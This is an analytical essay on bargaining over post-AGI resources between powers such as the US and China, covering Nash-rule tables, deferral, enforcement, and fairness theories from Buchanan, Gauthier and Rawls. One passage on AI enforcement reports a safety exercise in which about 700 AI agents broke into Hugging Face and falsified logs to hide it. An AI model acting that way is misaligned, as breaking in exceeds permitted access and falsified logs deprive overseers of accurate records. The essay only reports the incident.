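The sure amount with a utility of 2 is 10², or 100 units. An even split would give each side 5,000. The gamble also pays about 5,000 on average, so the deal doesn't create any resources. It benefits the two sides only by removing the risk of ending up with 1.

The figure of 100 depends heavily on how badly the loser does. If the loser could keep its present 10 units, the gamble would be worth 316. If the loser still fell to 1, but there was an even chance that neither side would become dominant and both would reach 5,000, the gamble would be worth about 700. An even split is far better in both cases.

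If party 1 wins with probability p, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) to party 1 and 10^(4(1 − p)) to party 2. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 after each party gets that much.

| Party 1's chance of winning | Worth of the gamble to party 1 | Worth of the gamble to party 2 | Surplus | Party 1's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 50% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | 78% |
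| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | 88% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 | 94% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | 98% |

An even split has a utility of about 3.7 for each side. Party 1 prefers it to the gamble as long as 4p is below 3.7, which means that p, its chance of winning, is below about 92%. Party 2 has the same limit, so both sides prefer the split only if party 1's chance is also above about 8%. Outside that range, one side would rather race.

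Making the deal before the race ends changes the disagreement point. At that stage, each party's fallback is a gamble, worth 100 to each of them at even odds. Once the race is over, their fallbacks are 10,000 and 1, and there is nothing left to negotiate.

This doesn't guarantee equal terms. If the race will start automatically when talks fail, the gamble is the disagreement point, and the last column of the table shows that the split under Nash's rule then follows the odds closely. If the powers could instead stay at 10 units each indefinitely, racing would be an outside option. Nash's rule would start from (10, 10) and give an even split, and neither side could credibly threaten to race until its chance of winning passed 92%. A weaker power would therefore gain a lot from any arrangement that kept the race from starting during talks.

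The 10 units each side holds today don't affect the gamble directly, but present holdings affect the odds of winning it. A country with most of the world's AI chips is more likely to win, so an early deal can carry some of today's imbalance into the final shares.

### What waiting costs

News can change rational parties' estimate of the odds, but they can't expect it to move in a particular direction. If they expected 80% to become 85%, they would already say 85%. Suppose party 1's chance of winning is 80% today and will soon be either 95% or 65%, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 now and will either fall to 3,689 or rise to 9,577, for an average of 6,633. Forethought shows that the expected surplus shrinks from any starting odds, because a move towards certainty always reduces the surplus by more than an equal move the other way increases it.

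The leader, party 1, may still prefer to wait. If the parties would split the surplus equally whenever they settled, party 1 would get about 5,800 today, or either 8,150 or 5,190 later. Waiting is worth a sure 6,500 to party 1 but only 2,980 to party 2, which would get 4,200 today. These two values add up to about 9,480, less than the 10,000 available now, so both parties would do better by settling now at (6,760, 3,240) than by waiting. Party 2 can therefore get an early deal by accepting nearly 1,000 units less than the 4,200 it would get from an equal split of the surplus today.

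Oil companies with leases above the same reservoir have faced a similar choice. Each owns whatever it pumps, so they drill too many wells, the pressure falls, and much of the oil stays underground. All of them could gain by letting one firm run the field and dividing the revenue. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, found that firms agree fairly easily on simple shares before drilling, when nobody knows which leases are best. After drilling, each firm has its own data and its own estimate of its lease's value, and talks stall. On the Prentice field in Texas, disagreements about the rock helped delay a deal for nine years.

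Federal rules encouraged firms to agree during exploration, while Texas and Oklahoma allowed joint operation only after firms had developed a field. Jointly operated fields accounted for a much higher proportion of production in Wyoming, where most of the land is federal, than in either of those states. The comparison supports making deals early, though courts could enforce the oil contracts. The US and China are also past the exploration stage in one respect, since both know roughly who has more chips.

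Models of environmental treaties support a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone dislikes risk. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argue that countries form coalitions more easily when they are alike, and that they are more alike before they learn who will benefit most. In their model, three countries can sustain a treaty that includes all of them if they negotiate before finding out, but never if they find out first. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, add that payments between countries can undo the harm from learning. Learning who will benefit does more harm than learning the size of the total benefit. Parties to a deferral could therefore study how valuable space is without much damage to the talks, but learning who will get there first would be more damaging.

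### Different attitudes to risk and different forecasts

Suppose party 1 values every unit equally, while party 2 keeps its logarithmic utility. At even odds, the gamble is worth about 5,000 units to party 1, so it gains nothing from an even split. Party 2 would still accept anything above 100. Nash's rule gives party 1 about 8,600 and party 2 about 1,400, so the party more willing to gamble on controlling everything gets most of the units without having to gamble.

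If both sides valued every unit equally, sharing would bring no gain unless the race was dangerous. If the race had a 10% chance of ruining both sides, sharing would create a surplus of 1,000.

Parties with different attitudes to risk can also insure each other against uncertainty about the size of the total. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob have an equal chance of both getting 100 units or both getting 10. Annie values every unit equally and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob promises Annie 30 units if they both get 100, and Annie promises Bob 8 if they both get 10. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66 units, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his gamble rises from about 32 to 35. Such contracts may be hard to enforce, because courts often won't recognise a promise to hand over income from a source that doesn't exist yet.

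None of these deals requires the parties to disagree about the odds. If they do disagree, parties with logarithmic utility can still reach a deal even when both are very overconfident. Two powers that each put their own chance at 80% would need only 1,585 units each, leaving 6,830 to divide. They would fail to agree only if each put its chance above 92%. Parties that value every unit equally can't agree if each thinks it has even a 51% chance.

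The parties may also be unsure whether anyone can win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. When they are confident that someone can build it and aren't too worried about a catastrophe, the laggard races out of desperation and the leader out of self-confidence. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational under more conditions.

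### Keeping the leader to the deal

A reader of Forethought's newsletter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier promises. The odds can still change after an early deal fixes the shares. In the main example, a party guaranteed 5,000 would do better to break the deal once its chance of winning a new race passed 92%.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a more general condition. Let W be the value of winning the race divided by the value of keeping the deal, c the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that whoever defects first goes on to win. If losing is worth nothing, a party keeps the deal as long as

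W × (1 − c) × q < 1

If W is 1.5 and c is 10%, the deal holds as long as q is below 74%. If W is 2 instead, the threshold falls to 56%, so even a small advantage from moving first would break the deal. In Forethought's example, W is 4/3.7, or about 1.08, which gives the 92% threshold again if there is no risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe may make deals look more stable than they are.

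Forethought's first remedy is for the two powers to grow in proportion. Each watches the other and answers small violations with limited retaliation. This works only if growth is visible, no single violation can be decisive, and both sides care enough about the future. American and Soviet arms treaties also relied on monitoring, through satellites and inspections.

Suppose two sides start equal and agree to grow at 20% a year, but one secretly grows at 30%. The faster side will have 52% of the total after one year and 60% after five. The other side can probably recover if it notices within a year, but it may not if it takes five years to notice. As in Fearon's model, the danger also depends on whether a modest lead is enough to win a war.

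Proportional growth resembles the frozen-shares baseline, but it also settles the final shares. It is unclear what the two sides should measure. Aarne and Petrie propose adding devices to AI chips that could prove how a country was using the chips without revealing its secrets. But if the two sides limited only the computing power used for training, a country with more chips overall could use its remaining chips to find better algorithms. Limiting what AI systems can do would be more direct, but it would require tests that a government couldn't cheat.

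Another of their options would let each side disable much of the other's AI computing power. The weaker side could use this ability to negotiate for a slowdown or for access to technology. Aarne and Petrie expect the leading side to prefer a narrower promise, such as not developing weapons that would defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents, which would let it keep pulling ahead. By the time somebody invented a weapon that the promise didn't cover, the weaker side might no longer be able to demand better terms.

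AI systems could also enforce the deal. Forethought suggests that each side could build systems that would automatically punish the other's violations, or that would damage its own side if that side cheated. The two powers could also create a joint military force under AI control. But each side would have to verify what the other's systems were designed to do, and anyone who captured a joint force would gain enormous power. Recent experience gives little reason for confidence in such systems. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

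Enforcement could also last too long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI systems might enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both sides had come to regret it. A country couldn't quickly abandon rules built into chips, but if it secretly found a way around them, it would be free of them while its rival remained bound.

### Committing before anyone is wise enough

Dividing resources early is one of the large decisions that a deferral is meant to put off. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave all citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

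An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad deal. Forethought suggests that a first agreement might cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with new talks near the end. But the new terms would reflect the balance of power at that time, and the approaching date might set off a race, as with reauthorisation clauses. For a party that discounts the future at 4% a year, the first 20 years make up a little over half of the value at stake. At 0.1%, they make up about 2%, so a 20-year deal would give a very patient party almost no insurance.

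The parties could also agree to void the deal if some future AI model, chosen in advance, judged that they had made it on poor reasoning. The model would need to distinguish a real mistake from the regret of whoever turned out to be unlucky. If voiding the deal restarted the race, the leader would have a reason to look for mistakes, so the agreement should include a safer fallback, such as a smaller guaranteed share for each side.

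Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the forum version posted by Forethought and finm (2026), went further and suggested that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This would avoid many early mistakes, but it would reopen the question of shares when everyone knew who was strongest. A principle that included a minimum share for each side would be safer.

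The best answer is probably to cap how much the parties commit. Forethought mentions 10% as a possible limit for individuals. If the two powers divided only 10% of future resources equally and left the rest to the winner, the loser would have about 500 units and the winner 9,500. With logarithmic utility and even odds, each side would value this deal as much as a certain 2,180 units, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with a full one, so even a small guarantee removes most of the danger. A capped deal is also easier to keep, because the winner gives up only 5% of what it could have had, and it leaves most of the resources open for later deliberation.

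### People outside the deal

A deal between two powers could leave everyone else with nothing. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that plans built around American interests could concentrate power in the US and China and exclude most of the world. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would stop dangerous AI development rather than divide resources, makes the US and China the only initial members of its governing council, though they could admit others later.

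The two powers would lose little by including everyone else. If they reserved half of the 10,000 units for the rest of the world, each would still get 2,500, which is 25 times what the gamble is worth to it at even odds. Both would prefer this to racing as long as neither side's chance of winning was above about 85%. But people outside the talks have no right to refuse the deal, so the two powers have no bargaining reason to reserve a share for them unless other countries use their leverage over chip production before the deal is made.

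The shares may also be very hard to change. In the oil fields that Libecap and Wiggins studied between 1948 and 1975, firms never revised their shares after joint operation began. Once one company ran the whole field, nobody could tell how much oil each lease would have produced alone. Similarly, after decades of proportional growth, nobody could say who would have won the race. This would make it harder for a rising power to demand a larger share, but also harder to correct an unfair division. Dividing space between two governments settles who should own it, a question that a deferral might be meant to leave open. If AI systems later gained the right to own property, everything might already have an owner.

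Forethought argues that even two independent systems would be better than one, because people could compare them and the systems could trade. In the forum discussion, OscarD worried that two camps spreading through space might fight, threaten each other or waste resources competing. OscarD would prefer the two powers to build one superintelligence together, with each having influence within it. The powers might even agree on a process of moral reflection, since each would expect it to vindicate its own values. Those conflicting expectations would help them reach a deal, but the result would probably disappoint one side, and the deal would have to hold anyway. Michael Dickens replied that governments able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely.

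### How far diplomacy is from such a deal

None of three news reports on the 2026 US-China AI talks mentions sharing future resources. At their September summit, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). President Trump said the US was at least a year ahead and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda of testing methods, human judgement and incident alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders then agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and Bessent said the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control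 AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear. VOA reports that he told a panel the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Forethought's model, two powers this optimistic about their own chances would still gain a great deal from sharing. But their governments may be less averse to risk than the model assumes, or may not expect the race to leave one side in control of everything. They may also doubt that anyone could enforce the deal, which is probably correct given the monitoring available today.

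## Whether interim holdings decide the outcome, and whether they should

If the parties don't agree on shares in advance, they will settle them after a period in which some of them have grown stronger. Supporters of deferral can still hope that waiting favours nobody, because it leaves every answer open. The argument against this hope has four premises:

1. The powerful accept a deferral only if it leaves them no worse off than they would be without one.
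2. The interim baseline therefore follows present power.
3. The parties reach the final settlement at least partly by bargaining.
4. Bargaining favours parties with better interim payoffs.

If all four claims are true, the settlement favours whoever was powerful when the deferral began. The weakest step is the inference that because the powerful have to consent, the baseline follows their power.

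### Who has to agree

If "the powerful" are the people who can block a deferral, it is almost true by definition that a deferral must not leave them worse off. It is less obvious who they are, since a company may own a great deal of compute and still be unable to block anything. Goldstein and Salib point out that if one private company owned all AI labour in a democracy, voters could easily expropriate it or regulate it heavily. Economic growth would suffer, but most people would receive more. A government that did this before a deferral began would cut the company's interim payoff without its consent.

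Some researchers fear that a state living on taxes from AI profits would stop listening to its citizens, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib reply that those states own the oil, whereas a democratic government would still have to win elections and collect taxes from private owners of AI. This reply is convincing as long as elections decide who governs. A company whose AI systems ran the police and the army might be able to ignore election results. American voters could also expropriate American companies without sharing anything with the rest of humanity, which has no vote there.

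The rich sometimes give up wealth to avoid losing more. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the poor can revolt. Suppose the rich receive 90 out of 100 and the poor receive 10. A revolt would destroy 40, succeed half the time and leave the winner with the remaining 60, so each side expects 30 from it. If the rich instead hand over 20, they keep 70 and the poor have 30, as much as they would expect from a revolt. But the poor have little reason to trust a promise of transfers if the danger of revolt will soon pass. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible, because a majority then sets the taxes and the rich can't easily take the vote back.

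A leading AI power that feared war or sabotage might likewise accept a baseline well below its present holdings. It would have less reason to do so if AI made resistance hopeless. Goldstein and Salib think it is hard to say whether new technology will help governments or rebels more.

Even a party that can block a deferral need not insist on a baseline that matches its power, because it cares about the total it receives from the interim period and the settlement. Suppose a leader expects 50 a year for ten years and 70 a year afterwards, and discounts the future at about 4% a year. It would do equally well with 30 a year for ten years and a guaranteed 80 a year afterwards. Present power still affects the overall deal, but it can do so through a promise about the settlement instead of the baseline.

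### Whether argument could replace bargaining

Parties would have nothing to bargain over if they came to share a moral view and cared more about what is best overall than about getting a large share for themselves. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether most people with power would, under good conditions, arrive at the correct moral view and act on it. The shared view would not have to be correct to make bargaining unnecessary.

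As Yudkowsky hoped, better knowledge and clearer thinking might remove some disagreements. For example, people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may really disagree about its consequences. Superintelligent AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections that last millions of years. People might also become so rich that they had little use for more personal consumption and spent most of their money on good causes.

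MacAskill and Moorhouse think these are weak grounds for expecting agreement. People agree about the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences both support better medicine today. With much more advanced technology, the first might want to create beings in uniform bliss with almost no preferences, and the second might see little value in such lives. Small differences in values could then lead to very different goals, just as two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

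Wealth doesn't seem to make people very altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6% of that income. People who have everything they need may still want more for selfish reasons, such as to collect galaxies or to make as many blissful copies of themselves as possible.

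Their main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the correct view would probably strike most people as alien. People may prefer not to learn it if believing it would move them to act against their own interests, and they may carry on as before if they can believe it without being moved. If there are no such truths, there is little reason to expect people to reach the same moral views. Even two people who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

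Goldstein and Salib doubt that people could avoid unwelcome moral arguments for long. A group that withdraws from debate can't reach potential converts, so it should lose ground to groups that keep talking. This reply depends on competition, and a party whose data centres keep growing whether or not it talks to anybody can stop listening without losing ground.

Partial convergence would do less than one might expect. Take the two parties with interim payoffs of 50 and 10 and a total of 100. Suppose that reflection leads each to share some of the other's aims, so that a unit the other side spends is worth a fraction of a unit to it. Nash's rule then gives these divisions:

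| Value to party 1 of a unit that party 2 spends | Value to party 2 of a unit that party 1 spends | Division |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (70, 30) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (70, 30) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (70, 30) |
| 0.5 | 0 | (50, 50) |
| 0 | 0.5 | (90, 10) |

If the parties become equally sympathetic to each other, the division stays the same, because an extra unit becomes less important to both in the same proportion. The division matters less to them, however. With sympathy values of 0.9, an equal split would raise party 2's payoff only from 93 to 95.

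If only one party comes to like its rival's aims, that party loses less by giving way, so it ends up conceding more. Each party therefore has a reason to avoid being persuaded, or at least to hide it, during a period meant for open-minded reflection.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in a minority reaching the correct view and then trading with everyone else, but they note that the result would still depend on power and on each side's fallback. Waiting could also make the bargain harder, because many people today could get most of what they want from modest resources. Once they have that, their remaining wishes may be for things they can never have enough of.

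The parties could also vote or appoint a judge. Neither method has to depend on holdings, but the parties would first have to agree on the voting rule or the judge, and a strong party can refuse a procedure it expects to lose under. Some bargaining therefore seems very likely, unless reflection produces far more agreement than it ever has.

### Trade and the first owner

Even if bargaining favours parties with better interim payoffs, this would matter less if trade later undid the effect of early holdings. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets move resources to their highest-value users "irrespective of who had them first". Rockefeller had a huge early lead in oil and Carnegie in steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Somebody may also invent a substitute for a resource while its owner hoards it and waits for a better price.

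A resource can end up with whoever uses it most efficiently regardless of who owns it, but ownership still affects the distribution of wealth. For example, Ana could earn 100 a year from a data centre, and Ben could earn 60. If Ana owns it, she runs it herself. If Ben owns it, he does better by renting it to her for, say, 80.

| First owner | Who runs the data centre | Ana's income | Ben's income |
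|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | 100 | 0 |
| Ben | Ana | 20 | 80 |

As Goldstein and Salib predict, Ana runs the data centre whoever owned it first. But suppose an empty star system then comes up for auction. Ana wants to leave it untouched, Ben wants to settle it, and each would spend a whole year's income to get their way. If Ana owned the data centre first, she wins the auction and the star system stays empty. If Ben owned it first, he outbids her 80 to 20 and settles the system.

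Ana and Ben have the same values in both cases and use the data centre equally well. In a market, the "highest-value user" is whoever will pay the most. How much people will pay depends on how much money they have as well as how much they care, so influence over values depends on ability to pay.

Borrowing solves this problem for the data centre but not for the star system. If Ana had no money, a bank could lend her the rent, because she would earn it back from the machines. An untouched star system earns nothing, so she couldn't repay a loan for it. Trade corrects initial holdings best when people want a resource to make money. It does much less when they disagree about what the resource is ultimately for, which is the kind of question a deferral postpones.

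Goldstein and Salib accept part of this. Like Ord, they want wealth transfers to correct what markets alone would produce. They also expect AI to make deals much easier to arrange. In the limit, they write, bargaining would eliminate inefficient allocations, and the main remaining question would be who starts with what. On that view, interim holdings matter more as markets improve.

Their historical examples also concern control of an industry more than personal wealth. The US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, but Rockefeller kept shares in the companies that replaced it and became even richer.

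Initial holdings matter much less if the parties share a good second choice, as in Rethink Priorities' moral parliament. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a hybrid good. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might together create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose two parties can each spend their own resources on their favourite project, or put resources into a hybrid. Nash's rule gives these payoffs, where 100 is what a party would get if everything went to its favourite:

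| Value of the hybrid to each party, compared with its favourite | Payoffs if they hold 77 and 23 | Payoffs if they hold 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (90, 90) | (90, 90) |
| 70% | (84, 38) | (70, 70) |
| 50% | (77, 23) | (50, 50) |

If the hybrid is good enough, all the resources go into it, regardless of who started with more. At 70%, the larger holder would do worse by putting everything into the hybrid than by acting alone, so it keeps about 45% of all the resources for its own project.

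MacAskill and Moorhouse expect few good hybrids between parties who always want more resources, because each view's best use of those resources is probably very specific. Similar views can be harder to combine than different ones. For example, two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. A good compromise is more likely when one side is easy to satisfy. People who want a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to people who want to create as much happiness as possible.

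Goldstein and Salib answer that even parties who always want more can gain from specialising and inventing things. One civilisation might study propulsion while another studied computing, and both would benefit from the results. But inventions that made everyone equally more productive would leave their relative positions unchanged.

Further experiments fit the earlier laboratory evidence that power affects a division, though often less than theory predicts. In an ultimatum game, one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* reports that changing the balance of power explained 19% of the variation in proposals, and that people accepted low offers more readily than in the usual game. *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions* (Lois and Riedl, 2022) reports three experiments in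 which both powerful and powerless participants mostly chose an equal or nearly equal split.

### Which advantages should count

Interim holdings may affect the settlement even if there is no good reason they should. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, uses an example to show that agreement alone doesn't make a division good. Rich and Poor can share $1,000 if they agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away if Poor refuses. Poor needs the money and accepts. They may even be equally satisfied, if $100 does as much for Poor as $900 does for Rich. Luban thinks most people would still be outraged, because Rich got this result by economic bullying.

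Three theories of where a fair bargain should begin lead to very different results for a company that gained its lead during the deferral period. Suppose that when the deferral began, the company held 30 units of compute and everyone else together held 30. The company then designed better chips and raised its holdings to 55, while everyone else reached 45. It then cut customers off from 15 units they had already paid for, so it now controls 70 and everyone else controls 30. An agreement would be worth 200.

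The economist James Buchanan argued in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) that reform has to start from the status quo, because that is where people are and because no outside observer has the authority to impose a better distribution. He did not claim that existing holdings were just. He counted a change as an improvement only if everyone affected agreed to it. He also saw property rights as growing out of a truce between people who could otherwise rob each other. If rights drift too far from what people could get by fighting, he argued, the stronger side will demand new terms.

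If nobody can make the company return the machines, Buchanan's approach starts from (70, 30), and an equal division of the surplus gives (120, 80). If a court could enforce the customers' contracts, their rights would be part of the status quo and the baseline would be (55, 45). The approach lets the parties negotiate without first agreeing about justice, but when enforcement is weak, it has the drawback of rewarding whoever acts first, as Judge Ebel's definition of the status quo does.

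The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), also derived morality from a bargain between people pursuing their own interests, but he restricted what they could bring to it. Under what he called the Lockean proviso, nobody may improve their position by making others worse off, unless this is necessary to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Others count as worse off if they do less well than they would have done in that person's absence. Pushing someone into a pond therefore makes them worse off, but failing to rescue someone who is already drowning does not.

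Under the proviso, the company has to give up the 15 units it took from its customers, but it can keep the 25 it gained from better chips. The baseline is (55, 45) and the settlement is (105, 95).

Other gains would be harder to classify. If the company had outbid everyone for a limited supply of chips, its rivals would be worse off than if it had never existed. But Gauthier would let two castaways each pick as much fruit as they could, since each would have had all of it if alone on the island, and the company could claim to be in the same position. The company might instead have grown through a gap in the rules while everyone else stopped building because the deferral agreement required it. Without the company, the others might have kept building, so it would have profited from their restraint even though it took nothing from them.

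The proviso offers little to people whom the company simply leaves behind, because it protects what they have made or would have had but gives them no claim to help. Someone with nothing to offer in a bargain may get no protection from it.

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to threat advantage, the bargaining power that comes from having the stronger threat, is not a principle of justice. One of his targets was the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's proposal for how a pianist and a trumpeter in neighbouring rooms should share their evenings for playing. The two disturb each other if they play at the same time. The trumpeter would prefer that noise to silence, but the pianist would prefer silence. The trumpeter can therefore threaten to play anyway, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 27 evenings for every 16 that the pianist gets.

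Rawls asked instead what people would agree to if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or place in society. He thought they would allow economic inequalities only if these made the worst-off people as well off as possible. On this view, neither the seized machines nor the better chips give the company a claim to a larger share. Its owners count only as people, so if they make up 1% of the population, equal shares would give them 2 units and everyone else 198.

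The owners could keep more if this helped others. Suppose letting them have 30 would encourage them to build enough to raise the total to 240. Everyone else would then have 210, which Rawls's principle favours over 198 if the gain reaches the worst off. Rawls designed the principle for the institutions of a single society, so applying it to the whole world, as here, goes further than he did.

| Approach | Baseline (company, everyone else) | Settlement |
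|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, if nobody can enforce the contracts | (70, 30) | (120, 80) |
| Gauthier | (55, 45) | (105, 95) |
| Rawls, with equal shares per person | Bargaining positions don't count | (2, 198) |
| Rawls, with an incentive for the owners | Bargaining positions don't count | (30, 210) |

The company would dislike Gauthier's terms but would still gain by accepting them, because it would get 105 instead of the 70 it has without an agreement. It would refuse either division under Rawls's approach unless someone could force it to accept.

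### When people think unequal bargains are right

People's moral judgements sometimes favour the stronger bargainer. In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman ran five preregistered experiments with 3,025 participants in the United States, who read stories about two men who would both benefit if one of them did something unpleasant. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get them back, one man must climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Sam has the stronger position because he would lose less if neither man climbed down.

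Participants rated how morally appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to do the unpleasant job, or to refuse to do it himself. On the scale, 0 meant extremely inappropriate, 50 neutral and 100 extremely appropriate. Later experiments averaged this rating with four others, such as how blameworthy the man was.

| What the man did | Source of the stronger position | Rating if he was the stronger party | Rating if he was the weaker party |
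|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the other to do it | Mainly less to lose | 60.3 | 42.1 |
| Refused to do it | Mainly less to lose | 53.2 | 32.2 |
| Refused (average of five ratings) | Mainly less to lose | 46.4 | 31.4 |
| Asked (average of five ratings) | Better alternatives | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Refused (average of five ratings) | Better alternatives | 40.9 | 31.9 |

The size of the advantage made almost no difference. In one story, the weaker man would lose a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000 if the deal fell through. Across all the stories, the average rating of the weaker party's refusal was 32.8 when he had the least to lose and 31.3 when he had the most. Participants seem to have considered who had more at stake, but not how much more. Under Nash's rule, by contrast, a larger gap between fallbacks leads to a larger gap between shares.

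These stories concern favours and refusals, whereas Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked neutral judges for the morally best split of a fixed amount. The two parties were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation in one study and could trade with a third party in another. In both, the judges overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers closely. When the money came from a donation, so that nobody had to agree to the split, the judges favoured equality or the disadvantaged party. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same reversal among 6,304 participants in nine countries.

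How people describe a deferral could therefore affect which settlements the public finds fair. If governments present the resources of space as something for states and companies to negotiate over, many people may accept a larger share for the leader. If they present them as a common inheritance, the same people may want equal shares or more for the poor.

The experiments give the company in the example only limited support, because Sam did nothing wrong to get his advantage, whereas the company took machines from its customers. Le Pargneux and Cushman did not test advantages gained by taking from others, but they expect people to condemn extortion. They also warn that the intuition they found may help inequality persist. In one of their stories, a businessman with plenty of other partners gets the same deal as a man with none, and participants think it more acceptable for the businessman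 to refuse the tiring journey needed to close it.

### Terms that both sides would keep

Gauthier used a story about masters and slaves to explain why a bargain shouldn't start from past coercion. The masters spend a lot on guards and whips, and the slaves suffer from them. Someone proposes that the slaves go on serving voluntarily while the masters put the whips away. Both sides would be better off. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving, because they agreed only under a threat that no longer exists.

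The weaker parties to a deferral could have the same reason to abandon a settlement that rewarded the company for seizing their machines. They might sign it because they needed the benefits, then break it as soon as they were strong enough. Buchanan's warning applies to the company, which would have a reason to overturn a settlement that gave it less than it could get alone.

In the example, the company needs at least 70 to prefer an agreement. Suppose everyone else would respect a settlement only if it gave them at least 45, which is what they had before the company cut them off. If the agreement is worth 200, the company could receive anything from 70 to 155. If it is worth 120, the range shrinks to between 70 and 75, and below 115 no division meets both conditions.

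The company's growth could also use up this room. Once it held 160, it would reject any deal that left everyone else with more than 40 of the 200. They might have to accept those terms, but the company would then have to keep enough power to enforce them.
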